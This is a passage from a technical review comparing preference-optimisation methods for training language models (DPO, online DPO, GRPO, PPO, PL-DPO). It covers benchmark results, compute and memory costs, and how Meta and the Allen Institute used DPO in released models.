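GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on the larger model, but its lead was very small on MATH. Part of the lead may come from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. The scoring accepts only answers in an exact format, and the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under that rule and 62.9% under a more lenient one.

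Two other versions of GRPO, which compute the loss over whole answers rather than token by token, scored 39.6% and 5.2% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The choice between versions of GRPO therefore mattered more than the choice between GRPO and DPO. Li had no GRPO results for the larger models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised accuracy from 75.8% to 83.9%, while supervised fine-tuning reached only 76.4%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning had scored higher than DPO.

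Li's finding that no DPO variant significantly beat plain DPO is weaker evidence than it sounds. ORPO and DPO-Positive scored about 4 points higher than DPO on average, but those gains were not significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. With only five runs per variant, a real gain of that size could easily miss significance. Li also left every variant at its published default settings.

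Lanchantin and colleagues provide the cleanest test of whether GRPO's advantage comes from its loss or from its fresh samples, because they also ran DPO online. On Math500, online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other, and both scored well above offline DPO. Two further tests gave similar results.

| Training | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 36.4% | 28.8% |
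| Online DPO | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 38.8% | 33.6% |

The differences between the last two rows are within the margin of error. On everyday requests, the result depended on the judge. GRPO scored about 4 points higher on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge, but online DPO led 62.8 to 59.1 when the judge was an older version of GPT-4. So with fresh answers, the DPO loss performs about as well as GRPO, and much of the gap in Li's experiment could come from the fixed pairs.

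Smaller studies have sometimes found that DPO does better than GRPO. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to write plans for an agent. The agent succeeded on 21% of tasks after DPO and 18% after GRPO. *StatLLaMA* (2026) adapted a small Llama model to statistics. One fine-tuned model scored 57.9% on GSM8K after DPO, and two GRPO runs from the same model scored 55.4% and 57.2%. The GRPO runs used different settings and data, and neither study shows how either method would do after thorough tuning.

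### What this means for ranked lists

All these experiments trained DPO on pairs, so none of them compares PL-DPO with PPO. The closest result is from Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, where PRO scored 0.529, slightly below the supervised model's 0.532 and far below PPO's 0.718. PRO had beaten PPO in an earlier experiment, but the PPO model there was barely better than supervised fine-tuning.

PRO's poor score doesn't show that PL-DPO would also score poorly, because PRO uses no reference policy and was trained only on pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. DPO, trained on the same pairs, scored 0.611.

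Fresh samples should help with lists as they do with pairs, because a fixed list also goes out of date as the policy changes. DPO on lists should also still depend on a reference policy that matches the data.

The size of PPO's lead over DPO is harder to generalise to training on ranked lists. In earlier tests, training on eight answers instead of one pair raised a Mistral model's win rate by almost nine points, more than the gap between DPO and PPO in many of these comparisons. But PPO can also fit its reward model to whole lists, and would probably gain from doing so. A fair test would give both methods identical lists, fit PPO's reward model with the Plackett-Luce likelihood, and tune both methods over wide ranges. If a reward model ranked the answers, PPO could use that model directly, and PL-DPO's main advantage would be that it needs less compute.

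### Compute and memory

OpenAI used 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for supervised fine-tuning of its largest InstructGPT model and 60 for PPO, about 12 times as much. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. *Large Language Models* (2026) repeats these figures and points out that they don't cover everything post-training requires.

On smaller hardware, *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that fitting a reward model on two GPUs took one to six hours, depending on the dataset, and that one PPO run took another 12 to 18 hours. DPO does not require fitting a separate reward model.

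For a network with P parameters and T tokens of answers, DPO needs about 6PT operations to update the policy and 2PT to run the reference policy, or 8PT in total. By the counts given earlier, PPO with four networks of equal size needs roughly 20PT and also has to generate the answers. If the reference log-probabilities are stored, DPO needs only 6PT operations for a second pass over the data, the same as supervised fine-tuning on those tokens.

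The real gap can be much wider than these counts imply, because generating text token by token uses the hardware inefficiently. In Li's experiments on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods and was slightly less accurate. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning. Each GRPO run also used two GPUs, while the offline methods needed one.

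DPO trains one network and keeps one frozen, while PPO trains two and keeps two frozen. If the networks are all the same size, DPO's weights and optimiser state take half as much memory as PPO's, or less if developers unload the reference policy. Both methods also need memory for the intermediate results computed on the answers. This amount depends on batch size and answer length, so the ratio in an actual run can differ.

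Online DPO loses most of the saving in computation. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and another 8 to generate answers.

### DPO in released models

Xu and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with reward models and PPO, while many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO.

Meta used DPO to train Llama 3, a model of more than 400 billion parameters released that year. It ran several rounds of post-training, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on recent human comparisons. Meta had also tried PPO, but reported that DPO needed less computation at that scale and gave better results, especially in following instructions. It still trained a reward model, which it used to select good answers for the supervised stage. Meta also added a small supervised loss to DPO and left formatting tokens out of the comparison, which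 made training more stable.

The Allen Institute for AI used DPO more narrowly in Tülu 3, also from 2024, as the second of three training stages. It followed supervised fine-tuning and used pairs of answers that a language model had judged, including some answers from the Tülu model itself. The last stage was PPO, with rewards for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The institute kept this order for its Olmo 3 reasoning models in 2025 but replaced PPO with a method based on GRPO. The DPO pairs for those models each contained a preferred answer from a strong model and a rejected one from a much weaker model, so developers didn't need a judge to choose the better answer.

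This division fits the experiments fairly well. DPO does best where answers are open-ended and fresh samples take a lot of work to judge, while reinforcement learning works better where a program can check as many new answers as the model can write. Lanchantin and colleagues likewise describe DPO as a popular choice for open-ended tasks and GRPO as the usual one for training models to reason. Their results suggest that using GRPO for reasoning is partly habit, since online DPO did about as well on mathematics.
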